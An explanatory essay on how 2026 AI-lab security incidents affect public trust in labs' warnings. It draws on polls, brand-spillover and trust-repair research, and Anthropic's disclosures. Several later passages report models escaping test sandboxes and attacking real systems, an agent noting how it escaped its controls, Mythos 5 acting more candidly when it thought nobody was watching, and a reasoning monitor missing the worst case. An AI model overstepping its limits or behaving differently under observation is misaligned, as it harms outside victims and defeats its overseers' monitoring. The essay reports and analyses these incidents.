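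Party politics affects these figures. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap had grown to 12 points by 2026, whereas Anthropic's gap was one point. President Trump has dismissed the talk of extinction, and 60% of his voters saw at least a moderate risk of it, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's. A change in a company's average score may therefore reflect one party's growing support for it rather than anything the company leaked.

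Small differences in question wording can matter more than any of this. Gallup's 39% and Quinnipiac's 55% both refer to people who think AI does, or will do, more harm than good. But Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of each, and 52% of its respondents chose that. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that 56% of the 2,011 registered voters HarrisX polled in July, as the news from Hugging Face was breaking, had a favourable view of AI. Someone could accurately cite the HarrisX figure as evidence that Americans like AI, or Quinnipiac's as evidence that they fear it.

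None of the questions above covers whether respondents had heard of the Mythos breach or the attack on Hugging Face, so pollsters can't use them to compare people who knew about a failure with people who didn't. That comparison would be imperfect anyway, because people who follow AI news differ from everyone else. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything.

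### The experiment that would isolate it

Researchers can avoid all of these difficulties by randomly assigning what people read. They would first ask a representative sample how much they trust AI labs and how likely, from 0 to 100%, they think a serious AI disaster is within the next ten years. A week later, they would randomly divide the participants into four groups. The first would read a neutral article about a lab, the second the lab's warning, the third an account of its security failure, and the fourth that account followed by the warning. Everyone would then answer the original questions again.

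The groups who read no warning are essential, because they separate what the failure itself does to belief from what it does to the next warning. Suppose the average answers about a disaster came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | No warning | Warning | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Failure | 28% | 33% | +5 points |

The discount that people apply to the warning because of the failure is

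(30 − 20) − (33 − 28) = 5 points.

The failure has halved the warning's effect. Yet a pollster who compared people who had heard only the warning with people who had heard about both would find belief higher in the second group, at 33% against 30%, and might report that the failure had not weakened the lab's message. The warning multiplies the odds of belief by about 1.7 without the failure and by about 1.3 after it. Researchers could compare those ratios directly with the ones given by Bayes' theorem.

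Questions about trust would need the same care. Asking separately about the lab's ability, benevolence and integrity would show whether people thought it was clumsy or dishonest. Researchers should also vary the type of failure, because a misplaced file, strangers using a restricted model and a model breaking into another company ought to affect belief differently. A question about support for independent testing would cover the third outcome.

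Measuring a discount takes a lot of people, since it is a difference between two differences. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = (2.8 × 2σ / d)²

where σ is the typical spread of people's answers and d is the smallest discount worth finding. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a discount of that size at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With a spread of 30 points and a discount of 5, n is about 1,130, so four groups need about 4,500 people. Testing all three kinds of failure takes eight groups and about 9,000.

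The first round of questions reduces the number of people the experiment needs, because researchers can adjust for what each person thought beforehand. In Annenberg's panel, people's spring and summer answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64. That would cut the required sample by about 40% (the square of 0.64), to roughly 2,700 people for the four-group version. The climate experiment by Attari and colleagues was larger than that. Anthropic, which has already paid for interviews with nearly 52,000 Americans and plans to repeat them regularly, could include the experiment in its next survey, although sceptics would trust the result more if someone else ran it.

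Choosing which security failure to describe to participants is difficult. Many will already know about the Hugging Face attack, including people in the control group, so the experiment will understate the effect. An invented lab avoids that problem but has no reputation to lose, a drawback it shares with Slovic's imaginary nuclear managers. A sensible compromise would be a real incident that few people noticed, such as Mythos's escape from its test environment. Researchers should still ask participants afterwards whether they had heard of it, and question them again a month later, because a reaction that fades within days will hardly affect how people respond to the next warning.

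Such an experiment would measure how a failure affects people who read about it. It would not show how many people read about failures in ordinary life, or what they make of them amid other news. To learn that, pollsters need to ask the same question in the same words, often enough to have a recent result from before the next incident. YouGov asked Americans a suitable question about the leaders of major AI companies on November 13 (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026). If YouGov asks it every week, it will have results from before and after the next break-in. If it also asks "Which of these events have you heard about?", it could compare changes among people who had heard about the break-in and those who hadn't.

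## Does one lab's failure damage the credibility of the whole field?

Most of the polls asked about AI companies or their leaders as a group, so they can't show whether OpenAI's break-in reduced trust in Anthropic. Marketing researchers have studied the same problem with hamburgers, cars and running shoes, because companies want to know whether a rival's scandal will bring them customers or hurt them too. They use the term "spillover" for the harm that one organisation's failure does to the reputations of others in its field. In AI, spillover could reach beyond the companies. Someone who has stopped trusting OpenAI might stop listening to Anthropic, and then to a professor who has never worked for either.

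### When a scandal spreads

In *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, Roehm and Tybout (2006) ran three experiments to find out when a scandal at one brand affects its competitors. They relied on a theory of how people use information, which Arway (2019) explains in *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects*. Under this theory, news about one brand changes a person's opinion of another brand only if the first brings that brand to mind and the news seems to reveal something about it. News of contaminated beef at McDonald's meets both conditions for other hamburger chains, because people think of the chains together and they all sell beef.

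When the fast-food brand in a scandal was typical of its category, the scandal lowered people's opinion of the whole category. Roehm and Tybout also asked participants to think about the differences between Nike and Reebok before considering a pollution scandal at Nike. Those participants judged Reebok less likely to be involved in such a scandal.

The experiments also found that a denial helped a rival that people already suspected but hurt one that nobody suspected. Roehm and Tybout wrote that denial "will boomerang if no spillover has occurred". The harm presumably comes from giving people an idea they didn't have before.

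A 2009 salmonella outbreak fits the first half of that advice. Contamination at the Peanut Corporation of America led companies to recall more than 3,900 products. Ordinary jars of peanut butter were not contaminated, but their sales fell anyway. According to research that Arway cites, Peter Pan advertised the safety of its product and lost 45% of its sales, while Skippy kept quiet and lost 54%. A comparison of only two brands is weak evidence.

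Car recalls can also hurt rival companies' sales. The American Marketing Association's *Brands may suffer impact from rivals bad press* (2017) reports that a 1% rise in expressed concerns about a rival model line cost a car maker about $3.8 million a month in sales. The effect was greatest when the troubled brand dominated the market or came from the same country as the car maker. Advertisements apologising for a recall sometimes increased the damage by drawing attention to the recall.

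Less famous brands can also do damage, though. Washington State University's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants* describes an experiment in which an imaginary food scare at a small chain hurt big chains more than a scare at a big chain hurt small ones. This seems to conflict with the idea that the typical brand does the most harm.

A company's failure sometimes helps its rivals. *On the tip of the brain* found that after a 2015 outbreak of *E. coli* at Chipotle's Seattle restaurants, other restaurants' reputations improved, but only if they were Mexican restaurants near a Chipotle, and only while the outbreak was on people's minds. The paper attributes the gain to the cause of the failure, which lay in practices that set Chipotle apart from its competitors. The theft of customer data from Target in 2013 had the opposite effect. *Birds of a feather* (Kashmiri,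 Nicol and Hsu, 2017) followed the shares of 168 American retailers and found that the news hurt Target's competitors as well, although strength in information technology, marketing and social responsibility gave some protection. Every large retailer keeps customer data, so investors had reason to worry that others would be hacked too.

Spillover therefore depends heavily on whether people blame something peculiar to the offender or something the whole trade does.

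### Two industries that organised after a disaster

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear power companies concluded that the public and regulators would not tell them apart. That year, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes the institute's founding chairman, who explained that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

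The evidence supports his claim about the damage. Shares in American electric utilities lost value as a group after the accident, and almost thirty years later regulators had still not approved a new nuclear plant. The evidence that the remedy worked is much weaker. The institute began work within months, so there is no long period after the accident without it to use for comparison, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 gave people a new reason to worry regardless of how American plants were run.

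The chemical industry makes a better test because its safety programme began five years after its disaster. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. In late 1989 the industry's American trade association introduced Responsible Care, a safety programme mandatory for its members. Barnett and King could therefore compare accidents before Bhopal, between Bhopal and the programme, and after the programme began.

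They collected newspaper reports of fires, explosions and leaks from 1980 to 2000. They left out Bhopal itself, accidents that hurt nobody, and accidents that coincided with other company news, which left 92. For each one they measured what happened to the shares of other companies, out of 735 with chemical operations. They estimated how a share normally moves with the market, and treated any departure from that as the effect of the news:

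expected return = a + b × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here a and b come from the share's behaviour over roughly the previous year. If a is zero and b is 1.2, the share should rise 1.2% on a day when the market rises 1%. If it falls 0.5% instead, its abnormal return is −1.7%. Barnett and King added up the abnormal returns to the fifth day after each accident.

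Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of the Responsible Care programme, it cost them about 1.1%, and after the programme began the loss was negligible. For a company worth $5 billion, an accident at another company's plant cost about $15 million in the early 1980s and $55 million in the late 1980s.

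To test whether Bhopal had faded from memory, Barnett and King added the time since the disaster to their analysis, but it explained nothing further. They also found that accidents at companies in the programme did less damage to other companies, but that members were no better protected than non-members from other companies' accidents.

Other researchers had found that members did not cut their pollution faster than non-members. Barnett and King suspect that the benefit came from communication, since members gave thousands of plant tours, talked to local officials and passed on information quickly after accidents. They did not measure this communication, so their explanation remains a guess.

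Share prices reflect what investors expect, including new regulations and lost customers, so they don't directly measure public trust. Barnett and King measured how much accidents reduced other companies' value, not whether the programme made accidents rarer, so their result doesn't show that an industry body would make AI labs more trustworthy. A smaller loss of value suited companies that wanted to reassure people, but a lab that wants people to take a danger seriously has a more complicated aim.

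### When the people giving the warning are embarrassed

Unlike nuclear and chemical companies, which told the public that they had things under control, climate scientists were warning of a danger when someone broke into servers at the University of East Anglia in November 2009 and published thousands of their emails. *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?*, in The Week, recounts how people who denied climate change picked out the worst-sounding passages and presented them as proof of a conspiracy. Some months later, an unsupported claim about Himalayan glaciers turned up in a report by the United Nations climate panel.

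*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach et al., 2013) compared national surveys of Americans from 2008 and 2010. Over that period, Americans' trust in climate scientists fell, as did their belief that the climate was changing and their sense of how dangerous this was. The paper concluded that the Climategate emails had a significant effect on both trust and belief. A safety-focused lab should fear the same pattern, because people who stopped trusting climate scientists had less reason to worry about climate change.

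Trust in the scientists fell mostly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, many of whom presumably disliked the policies that the findings supported. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming. Leiserowitz and colleagues also considered other explanations for the decline, including changes in the economy, a new president, the amount of news coverage and that winter's unusual weather.

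Jon Krosnick, a Stanford researcher who had studied opinion for 30 years, thought the scientific community was "overreacting" to Climategate. Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that climategate has had limited impact* quotes him as saying that regard for climate scientists was very unlikely to have fallen sharply since his 2009 survey. He had not yet repeated the survey, so he was partly extrapolating from experience. But Ralph Cicerone, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, said that the loss of confidence in climate science was already affecting other fields, according to Environmental News Network's *Confidence in Scientists Dropping as Result of "Climategate"*. He was relying on polls that showed a general decline in Americans' faith in science but did not show that Climategate caused it.

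The emails damaged trust because they seemed to show that the scientists were dishonest. A misconfigured website or a stolen password would probably have done much less damage. The closest equivalent in AI would be leaked messages in which a lab's staff privately mocked the dangers it warned about. No leak from the labs since 2023 has exposed anything like that, as far as anyone has reported.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is a closer match for an AI lab in another respect, because it handles dangerous things and also warns the public about them. In June 2014 the agency disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out anthrax samples without making sure the bacteria were dead, which put dozens of its staff at risk. In July it admitted that another laboratory had contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a deadly strain of bird flu and shipped it to a different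 government department. Nobody fell ill. The director closed both laboratories and stopped shipments from the agency's high-security ones.

By the end of September, doctors in Dallas had diagnosed the first case of Ebola in the United States. The CDC projected that the epidemic in West Africa could reach 1.4 million cases by January if other countries did not do more, and told Americans that their own risk was low. Then two Dallas nurses caught the disease, and it emerged that the CDC had not stopped one of them from flying with a raised temperature.

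Gallup found in November that half of Americans rated the CDC's work as excellent or good, down from 60% in 2013. Ebola came between the two polls and received far more attention than the anthrax incident, so the polls are almost no help in measuring the effect of the laboratory lapses. But the episode does show that people can doubt an agency and still fear the disease it is dealing with, since many Americans were more worried about Ebola than the CDC thought they needed to be.

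The lapses did affect other labs in another way. In October 2014, the White House cited the accidents at federal laboratories when it paused funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause also covered university researchers who had no part in the CDC's mistakes. Officials had decided that if the CDC could make errors like these, others could too, though they had not necessarily lost confidence in those researchers.

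### The same fault at several labs

AI in the summer of 2026 was highly exposed to spillover under Roehm and Tybout's conditions. If any AI company is the typical brand, it is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the product most people think of when they think of AI. Anthropic, its closest competitor, is also in San Francisco and warns of similar dangers. Within about two weeks of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AISI disclosed that models had attacked real targets during tests of their hacking skills.

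Rivals shared the fault, since Anthropic's and Meta's accidents both happened in tests run with the same contractor, Irregular. Irregular's spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company had fixed the problems and was writing new standards for safe testing. Hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of Irregular, but like the small restaurant chain in the Washington State experiment, it could embarrass much bigger companies.

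Sharing a supplier could make the labs look better or worse. Because of it, the Anthropic and Meta cases are partly one failure that newspapers reported as two, so they are weaker evidence about each company's own habits. But it also means that fierce competitors, which the public might expect to check one another, were relying on the same people for the same safeguard.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that safety practice is poor throughout the industry or sound throughout it. If it is poor, each lab has a 60% chance of losing control of a model in a given year, and if it is sound, a 10% chance. (The numbers are invented, and the labs' failures are otherwise independent.) Before any failure, she should put the chance for any one lab at 35%. Then one lab fails:

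P(practice is poor) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

P(another lab fails) = 0.86 × 0.6 + 0.14 × 0.1 ≈ 53%

After a failure at a second lab with a separate cause, the chance of a failure at a third is about 59%. If the two failures had the same cause, a sensible person should count them as one and keep the estimate near 53%, but worry more about other labs that use the same contractor. Most of the change comes from the first failure. OpenAI's break-in, which nobody has attributed to Irregular, was enough to give a sensible person doubts about Anthropic nine days before Anthropic confirmed them.

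During those nine days, Anthropic might have had the same sort of advantage as Chipotle's neighbours. If people thought OpenAI unusually reckless, a company known for caution would look better by comparison. A quick statement that this could not happen at Anthropic would have been false, and it would have backfired in the way Roehm and Tybout warned about. Anthropic instead searched its records and reported its own break-ins, which was more honest and showed that the fault was not peculiar to OpenAI.

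Anthropic told the Inquirer that "the field needs stronger, shared standards" for building and securing tests. Union Carbide's chairman had said something similar after Bhopal: "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." Both statements were largely right, though both companies had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board until 2023 and now directs a research centre at Georgetown University, attributed the failures at both OpenAI and Anthropic to the companies moving too fast to do things well. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, said the labs were "letting agents run wild" without watching them. Neither suggested that another lab was more careful.

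### Critics who have not failed

Distrust of the labs might not spread to the university researchers, independent evaluators and campaigners who give similar warnings, since most of them have no advanced models to lose control of. The table applies Roehm and Tybout's two conditions to people who warn about AI. Nobody has tested these predictions, which extend findings about shoes and hamburgers well beyond the original experiments.

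| Who gives the warning | Do people think of them when a lab fails? | Could they have the same fault? | Likely effect on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another lab that builds advanced models | Yes | Yes, and Anthropic did | Considerable damage |
| AISI, the British government's tester | Some people do | Yes, and it had its own incident | Some damage, mainly to confidence in its testing |
| A university researcher | Less often | Usually not | Little damage |
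| A campaigner for a halt to development | Yes, as an opponent of the labs | No | Possible gain |

The Inquirer reported that the disclosures had given "new ammunition" to people who want to stop or pause AI development, and activists protested outside one of OpenAI's San Francisco offices that summer. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who founded a nonprofit that opposes building superhuman AI, argued that companies that could not even contain their systems clearly did not know what they were doing. His warning did not depend on public trust in OpenAI, and the company's failure strengthened it.

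Axios reported that cyber and national security experts outside the labs had predicted this kind of attack for years. Chris Krebs, who led the government's cybersecurity agency during President Trump's first term, advised security chiefs to warn their boards about what was coming. Andrew Rubin, who runs a company that sells defences, said that "our defenses are not prepared to keep up". A listener who suspects the labs of using fear as marketing could suspect him too.

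Outside critics are also less separate from the labs than they may seem. Toner sat on OpenAI's board. METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. People who think OpenAI exaggerated the attack to show off its product have reason to discount a professor who repeats OpenAI's account, unless the professor can cite Hugging Face's.

Before the summer's incidents, Americans already trusted independent experts far more than AI companies to decide how AI should develop. No poll has repeated the question since, so it is unclear whether that gap has grown or whether some people now see the experts and the companies as one group. The climate surveys give some reason to expect that the experts will keep most of the public's trust. Even after stolen emails embarrassed the climate scientists themselves, Americans trusted them more than anyone else on climate change.

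### What lawmakers and attorneys general did

When fifteen US state attorneys general responded to the summer's failures in early August, they put the blame on OpenAI. They wrote only to that company, although Anthropic had disclosed its own break-ins days earlier. Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that they demanded OpenAI keep even the notes its agent had left itself about escaping its controls. They also demanded that it stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly.

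On August 24, one of them, Alabama's Attorney General Marshall, went further and announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe had broken the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The phrase leaves open whether OpenAI couldn't or wouldn't do so, and the public has to decide that too. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, has also subpoenaed the company as part of a wider inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of its models (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*).

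Members of Congress were more inclined to treat the labs as a group. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that 51 House Democrats had signed letters to both companies and called for hearings. Democratic Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware also wrote to both companies, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted Altman and Amodei to testify.

State attorneys general and members of Congress may have responded differently partly because their jobs differ. An attorney general investigates a particular company for breaking a particular law, and OpenAI's case had a named victim and an attack that lasted for days. A member of Congress who wants new rules has good reason to show that the problem goes beyond one firm. Anthropic had reported its own incident, which may have made the states more lenient, but it still received letters from Washington.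 The 51 Democrats sent nothing comparable to Meta in that round, although Meta had the same kind of accident through the same contractor. Meta had disclosed the accident only days before, and a single case is easier to overlook. Meta had also never asked the public to see it as more careful than other companies.

None of these officials cited the failures as a reason to doubt that AI is dangerous. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, called the incident an "AI lab leak" and said it showed that Americans' worst fears about AI were "not just theoretical". People have used "lab leak" since 2020 for the theory that COVID-19 came from a Chinese laboratory, so the phrase encourages his voters both to fear the product and to blame its makers. In the same statement he promised to protect innovation and America's competitiveness.

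Officials are a poor sample of the public, because politicians who found the story overblown had no reason to write a letter about it, and those who did write gained attention by taking the danger seriously. But the letters and subpoenas show that a lab's loss of credibility need not weaken the case for acting on its warnings. To support his investigation, Marshall cited what OpenAI's models had done, not Altman's or Amodei's predictions.

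## What repairs trust after a security failure?

Alabama's attorney general could investigate OpenAI without trusting it, but OpenAI still wants people to trust it with their data and believe its reports about its own models. After a failure, a lab has to decide what to say, how soon to say it and what to change. Researchers have mostly studied what to say, often using fictional cases of people accused of offences.

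### The accountant and the tax return

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked 200 students to imagine they were managers hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter raised an unproven accusation from the applicant's last employer that she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, which put her competence in doubt, while others heard that she had done it on purpose, which put her integrity in doubt. The applicant then either apologised, taking full responsibility and saying it would not happen again, or denied everything and blamed office politics.

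In a second study, 444 students saw the same interviews and then read that the state accountancy board had found her guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales from students who never learned whether she was guilty and from those who learned that she was.

| Accusation | Her response | Integrity, guilt unknown | Hiring, guilt unknown | Integrity, guilt confirmed | Hiring, guilt confirmed |
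|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| Did not know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 4.22 | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Cheated on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 3.57 | 2.63 | 4.07 |
| Cheated on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 4.45 | 2.72 | 2.82 |

While the students did not know whether the job candidate was guilty, an apology worked better if she was accused of ignorance, and a denial worked better if she was accused of cheating. Her response changed how honest they thought she was, which accounted for the difference in their willingness to hire her. It hardly changed how skilled they thought she was.

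Neither response repaired all the damage. Kim and colleagues had 71 other students rate the applicant just before and just after the accusation, without hearing her answer. The accusation of cheating cut their willingness to hire her from 4.84 to 2.00, although nobody had proved anything. Comparing those ratings with the ones in the table gives a rough measure of repair:

share recovered = (rating after her response − rating after the accusation) / (rating before the accusation − rating after it)

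For the accusation of cheating, denial recovered about 86% of the loss ((4.45 − 2.00) / (4.84 − 2.00)), and apology recovered 55%. For the accusation of ignorance, apology recovered about 64% and denial 48%. These percentages are approximate because different students gave the ratings before and after her response.

### Why one lie weighs more than one blunder

Kim and colleagues explain the results by how much people infer from a single act. People know that skilled people sometimes perform badly, so they don't conclude from one poor performance that somebody lacks skill. But they assume that an honest person wouldn't cheat even when nobody was looking, while a dishonest person may behave well when it benefits them. They therefore treat one dishonest act as much stronger evidence of a person's character than one honest act.

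Likelihood ratios express the same idea. Suppose a competent accountant has a 10% chance of filing a wrong return by mistake in a given year, and an incompetent one has a 30% chance. A manager who began undecided should think it 75% likely, after one mistake, that the accountant is incompetent. Now suppose an honest accountant has a 1% chance of filing a false return on purpose and a dishonest one has a 30% chance. After one such return, the manager should think it 97% likely that the accountant is dishonest. (The numbers are invented.)

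An apology confirms that the act happened, which does much more harm to someone accused of dishonesty than to someone accused of a mistake. It also promises better conduct, but people more readily believe that someone will learn the tax rules than that a cheat will become honest. Kurt Dirks, one of the four researchers, said in WashU's *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that people give the dishonest act more weight than any later show of repentance.

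### When the guilt comes out

Once the accountancy board had confirmed the applicant's guilt, denial did worse than apology, because the students now knew that the denial had been a lie to the recruiter. The difference was largest for the mildest offence. An applicant who had not known the rules was rated 4.60 for integrity if she apologised. If she denied the offence, she was rated 2.62, about the same as the applicant who had cheated on purpose.

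Lying hurt the deliberate cheat less. Students were much less willing to hire her if she had denied cheating, but they rated her integrity about equally low either way. Kim and colleagues worried that guilty people therefore have too little reason to confess to dishonesty. When the board cleared the applicant of cheating, students were less willing to hire her if she had apologised (4.38) than if she had denied it (5.67).

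A lab should therefore admit its leaks and misconfigurations, which are lapses of ability, and deny false charges of dishonesty. If OpenAI did not stage the Hugging Face break-in as an advertisement, it should say so plainly. But the experiments do not support denying a lapse that other people can document. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, and models that break into someone else's computers will usually leave evidence there.

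Silence has the drawbacks of both apology and denial, because it neither disputes guilt nor promises improvement. In 2007, Ferrin and the same colleagues found that silence served the accused no better than an apology after an accusation of dishonesty, and no better than a denial after an accusation of incompetence. OpenAI said nothing in public about the 2023 theft from its messaging system for more than a year, so when the news came out it had to explain both the theft and the silence.

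### From one applicant to a whole company

The evidence on companies is less consistent than the evidence on job applicants. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared how six responses to failures of competence and of integrity affected customers' loyalty and satisfaction. Apology and denial were again the most effective, and they worked by changing how trustworthy customers thought the organisation was. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi summarise other research in which an organisation's moral failures reduced trust in it more than its mistakes did, and apologies for moral failures helped less. Apologies that mention changes of procedure seem more sincere.

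Denial can work for a company even where it failed for the accountant. When researchers gave participants strong evidence against an accused company, its denial still restored their view of its integrity and benevolence better than an apology did. The researchers called this a paradox, since honesty had hurt the company more than denial, at least in the short term. The difference may be that the accountant's managers had an official ruling, while the company's audience had only strong evidence. Companies might also get away with lies that would ruin a job applicant's chances. A lab that thinks only about its reputation over the next month therefore has some reason to dispute what it can.

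Nicole Gillespie and Graham Dietz argued in 2009 that an organisation needs to do much more than choose the right words, because its failures usually come from its leadership, procedures or culture. Their framework has four stages:

1. Immediate response: the organisation acknowledges the failure, expresses regret, announces an investigation and deals with any causes it already knows.
2. Diagnosis: it finds out what went wrong, promptly and openly.
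3. Reform: it apologises where it was at fault and changes what the diagnosis found.
4. Evaluation: it checks whether the changes have worked.

Gillespie and Dietz's theoretical framework combines controls that stop the organisation from failing again with conduct that shows ability, benevolence and integrity. Controls alone would make a lab safer to deal with but would not show that it means well. The theory is hard to test because researchers cannot randomly assign companies to have disasters, but it is still a useful checklist for the labs.

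### Announcing the bad news first

Trial lawyers often reveal the worst fact about their own side before their opponents can. Psychologists call this stealing thunder. In 1993, Kipling Williams and two colleagues found that a damaging fact did less harm with mock jurors when the side it concerned raised it first. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen later found that people thought an organisation more credible, and its crisis less severe, if it announced the crisis itself than if somebody else did.

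Disclosing bad news before others do is called stealing thunder. It looks honest, and listeners may assume that nobody would volunteer something terrible. Reporters also lose interest in a story that is already out. But in a 2003 mock trial by Williams and others, the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told the jurors that it had been used on them. People who call AI labs' incident reports marketing are similarly telling the public that disclosure is a tactic, which could make the reports less effective at repairing trust.

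The security company FireEye investigated break-ins for other organisations, so its own break-in was particularly embarrassing. On December 8, 2020, it announced that hackers, probably working for a foreign government, had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences. It published more than 300 countermeasures so that others could detect the stolen tools. Its shares fell 13% the next day.

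Five days after announcing its own breach, FireEye reported that the hackers had got in through a tampered update to SolarWinds' network software. About 18,000 organisations had installed the update. By the end of the month, FireEye's shares were well above their price before the announcement. People remember FireEye at least as much for uncovering the SolarWinds attack as for being one of its victims.

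FireEye's recovery fits the theory, but early disclosure may not have caused it. The SolarWinds attack frightened many organisations and made security companies' services more valuable, so FireEye's candour might have helped it much less if it had been the only victim. Its share price reflects expected profit as well as trust, and no similar company kept quiet about the same attack, so there is nothing to compare FireEye with. FireEye's staff also discovered the intrusion themselves, when someone registered a second phone to an employee's account, whereas OpenAI learned of its models' attack from the victim's announcement.

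### Three explanations in six weeks

Anthropic had the chance to be the first to disclose its incidents in July because two of the three victims had noticed nothing and the third had not contacted it. Its announcement on July 30 commended OpenAI for reporting its own break-in, then listed four differences between the two companies' cases. Anthropic said that its case involved an open connection, while OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw. It also said that it had found its incidents in a proactive review, although OpenAI's disclosure had prompted that review. The other two differences were its claims about an operational failure and a model that had stopped on its own, which it withdrew or weakened in September.

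This correction damaged trust in Anthropic more than an ordinary one would have, because it also undid the company's favourable comparison of itself with a rival. That comparison can look like public relations, even if Anthropic believed every word in July.

The change of explanation matters for trust because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the accountant filed the same incorrect tax return in both versions, and only the description made it a matter of competence or of honesty. A company that describes its own failure can shape its audience's judgment in the same way. Anthropic first gave the mildest description available, a faulty network setting, which is a mistake at a routine task. A model that disregards signs that it is attacking real people is a failure at the task Anthropic exists to do.

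Anthropic abandoned its milder account in two steps. On August 31, it attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, since the models seemed to interpret the evidence in ways that let them carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On September 9, Anthropic published experiments to support this explanation. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown single results from the incident, without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been at the time. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

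Gillespie and Dietz would probably approve of the diagnosis but criticise its timing. In July, Anthropic needed only to acknowledge the break-ins, help the victims and say that it was investigating. Instead it offered a cause within a week, and later blamed its mistake on rushing. The haste is easier to forgive because Anthropic published a correction that made it look worse, which a company protecting itself would have had little reason to do.

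Kim and colleagues define an apology as accepting responsibility and expressing regret, and neither the July post nor the August one does both. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", though the contractor Irregular had built the tests. In a 2006 follow-up to the accountant experiments, an apology for incompetence worked better when the apologiser took all the blame than when she shared it, which supports Anthropic's choice. However, Anthropic expressed no regret in either post to the organisations that Claude attacked, but it may have apologised to them privately.

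Readers who relied on the news could also miss the correction. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, emphasized the size of the search and the January case that Anthropic did not find until August. Stan also wrote that Claude had "believed" the false information that it had no internet access, which is close to the explanation Anthropic had withdrawn the day before.

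### Did the reforms work?

Anthropic's list of reforms is long and specific. Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test before they take effect and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to check that each exercise can be solved, because models given an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. It also asked them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), since a description can be false, as it was in all four cases.

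After a security failure, people may credit a company for reforms it began before the failure came to light. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic "is seconding" 150 product engineers to security. According to Anthropic, the transfer was temporary and began before the July incidents came to light, and most of the teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic made the order of events clear, but news readers would probably take the transfer as a response to the break-ins.

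Gillespie and Dietz's last stage, checking that the changes work, is the easiest for companies to skip. Anthropic did some of this checking in public. It found that its new blocking monitors would reliably have caught the behaviour in the incidents. Another set of monitors, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst case because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reported both the missed case and the 30% rate, which a company choosing only flattering results would have left out.

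In the search of 481 million records, a first scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Human staff could not have read them all, but a reader who doubts Claude's honesty has to rely on Claude's review of its own actions. The July search, which also depended on an AI agent, had missed a case.

Outside review matters to trust repair, and Anthropic was slow to arrange it. It was talking to METR in July, was still "planning" a review on August 31, and announced a signed agreement on September 9. By then OpenAI's review had been public for two weeks. The terms were broad. METR could see records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who were free to share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it.

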